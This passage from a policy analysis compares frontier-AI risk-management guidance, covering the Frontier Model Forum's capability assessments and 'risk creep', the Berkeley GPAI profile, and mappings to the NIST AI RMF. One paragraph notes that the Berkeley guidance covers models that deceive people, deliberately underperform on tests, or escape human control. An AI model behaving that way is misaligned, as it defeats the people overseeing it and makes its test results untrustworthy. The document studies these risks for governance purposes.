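| Relative capability assessment | Compare the new model with one they have already assessed | Use cheaper tests to compare a new model with one already studied |
| Bottleneck assessment | Test a skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm | Find the places in a chain of tasks where a model would help |
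| Threat simulation assessment | Have people work through much of an attack scenario safely, with and without the model | Run an uplift study |

The Forum suggests using the methods roughly in order from cheapest to most expensive. If a model scores consistently below an earlier model that was safe to release, testers may stop there. Otherwise, they look for a remaining bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, and simulate the threat if they can't find one. The Forum also recommends testing versions of a model that rarely refuse and leaving a margin in case prompting techniques improve after release. Both recommendations resemble NIST's advice.

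The Forum cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks and METR's research tasks as examples of bottleneck tests. It says its report mainly describes its own members' practices, so the report is good evidence of what developers were doing in early 2025 but poor evidence that NIST led them to do it. The Forum also points out that testers usually assess one model at a time, whereas an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details. It would be useful for any guidance to cover this problem.

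The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) doesn't cite NIST, though it does use other government sources. It quotes the US emergency management agency's definition of a catastrophe and cites the UK's National Risk Register. The paper traces safety frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023, and to older practice in fields such as nuclear energy and finance.

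The report splits the familiar capability-threshold method into two steps, with one threshold for capability and another for the risk that remains after safeguards. NIST's second draft follows a similar sequence, but so did earlier developer policies.

The Forum is most critical on marginal risk. It calls the problem of small increases adding up over a series of releases "risk creep". If a developer's limit were five extra successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, ten models that each added two would all pass, although together they would add 20. But the Forum also worries that a fixed baseline would hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. It leaves the question open, but one approach it mentions is for developers to promise safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to do the same.

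The Forum's members also differed on the baseline. Meta compared a model with existing tools, including other frontier models, which is close to NIST's approach. Amazon compared a model with publicly available research and existing tools. The Forum presents these as the companies' own choices, and a developer could have chosen either baseline without NIST.

On this evidence, the Frontier Model Forum does not adopt or adapt the misuse drafts, and it doesn't list them as sources for its thresholds. Its reports cover the same subject separately. The Forum published early best practices for safety evaluations on 31 July 2024, five days after the first misuse draft, so it had almost no time to respond to that draft.

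The Frontier Model Forum has since offered NIST its members' expertise, and the consensus it has developed among them, for use in a new standard on AI testing (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). If NIST accepts the offer and the standard includes the Forum's three kinds of assessment, members will be able to cite the standard for tests they were already running.

### The Berkeley profile asks for specific actions

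*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) explains what each AI RMF subcategory should mean for a developer of very capable models. The team, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, finished version 1.1 in January 2025. It marks some steps as the minimum it expects from anyone who uses the document.

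Subcategory Map 1.5 of the AI RMF calls only for an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, whereas Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. Under Manage 1.1, they tell developers to revisit those thresholds, along with the other minimum steps, when deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development or release.

| Subject | A matching SCF control | Berkeley guidance |
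|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Performance indicators for the security programme | Set limits that prevent unacceptable risks, and check them at major decisions |
| Testing | Testing for security, resilience and compliance | Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities |
| Risks that are hard to measure | A general control on AI governance | Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |

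The third comparison is looser than the others, because the SCF's governance control covers measurement only in general terms.

The Berkeley guidance also covers models that deceive people, deliberately do badly on tests, or escape human control. NIST left loss of control out of AI 600-1, so a developer following the Berkeley guidance would have to do more than one following only AI 600-1. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing much of the documentation, for example in system cards, but withholding details that would help attackers. Outsiders could then check some of what NIST lets companies keep in internal records.

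The first version dates from 2023, before the Profile. Version 1.1 added actions and resources from AI 600-1. Its list of changes doesn't mention AI 800-1, whose second draft came out the same month. The team also published a separate crosswalk to the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments, and a document that tries out the guidance on newer foundation models. The team describes these trials as retrospective, so they can show whether the guidance is usable and whether a developer has published enough for someone to apply it, but not whether the guidance changed how the developer built or tested the model.

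### What mapping is good for

The best argument for mapping is that it lets people compare practices that companies describe differently. A buyer could ask two developers for their entries under GV-1.3-003 and compare them. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for stricter regulation of high-risk AI, credits NIST with introducing a common language for risk management and laying the groundwork for voluntary commitments, but notes that companies are free to ignore the AI RMF. It argues instead for a regulator that examines technical evidence along with a company's safety culture and security practices.

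Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolving AI Risk Management* that companies' use of frameworks like the AI RMF is sporadic and selective at best, and at worst a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes" that makes harmful practices look legitimate. They propose a maturity model that uses the AI RMF to assess how fully an organisation has put recommended practices into use. This is better than checking whether its documents match the framework, though the result still depends on how much evidence the assessor sees.

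The buyer in the example could run into this problem. One developer might have written a plan for biological tests before training its model, while the other tests only for data leaks. If both report "AAT-10: in place", they look the same. The buyer could quickly tell them apart by asking for the plan's date, the threats it covers and the most recent decision that relied on it.

Mapping can have more force when a regulator or sector body turns the categories into things a firm must demonstrate. In February 2026 the US Treasury released a risk management framework for AI in financial services, with 230 control objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says these translate the AI RMF's principles into operational requirements for financial institutions. A bank that adopts them may start asking its AI suppliers for evidence. But this is unlikely to lead to better CBRN tests,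 because most of what a bank needs to know about a lending model has little to do with whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

Comparisons can also show what the standards lack. Researchers from several institutions, including one from MLCommons, contributed to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's comparison of developers' safety frameworks with international risk standards. They credit the frameworks with introducing concrete mechanisms, such as capability thresholds and evaluation triggers, and argue that frameworks and standards could each strengthen the other. The comparison includes suggestions for both but no new test.

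The Berkeley profile is the clearest case of a gap being filled, because it now includes actions from AI 600-1 that its 2023 version couldn't have contained. The profile is guidance, however, so the additions only have an effect if developers follow them. The SCF could fill its gap more easily by adding a control on what an AI inventory must contain. Companies audited against the SCF would then have to show that they record known problems.
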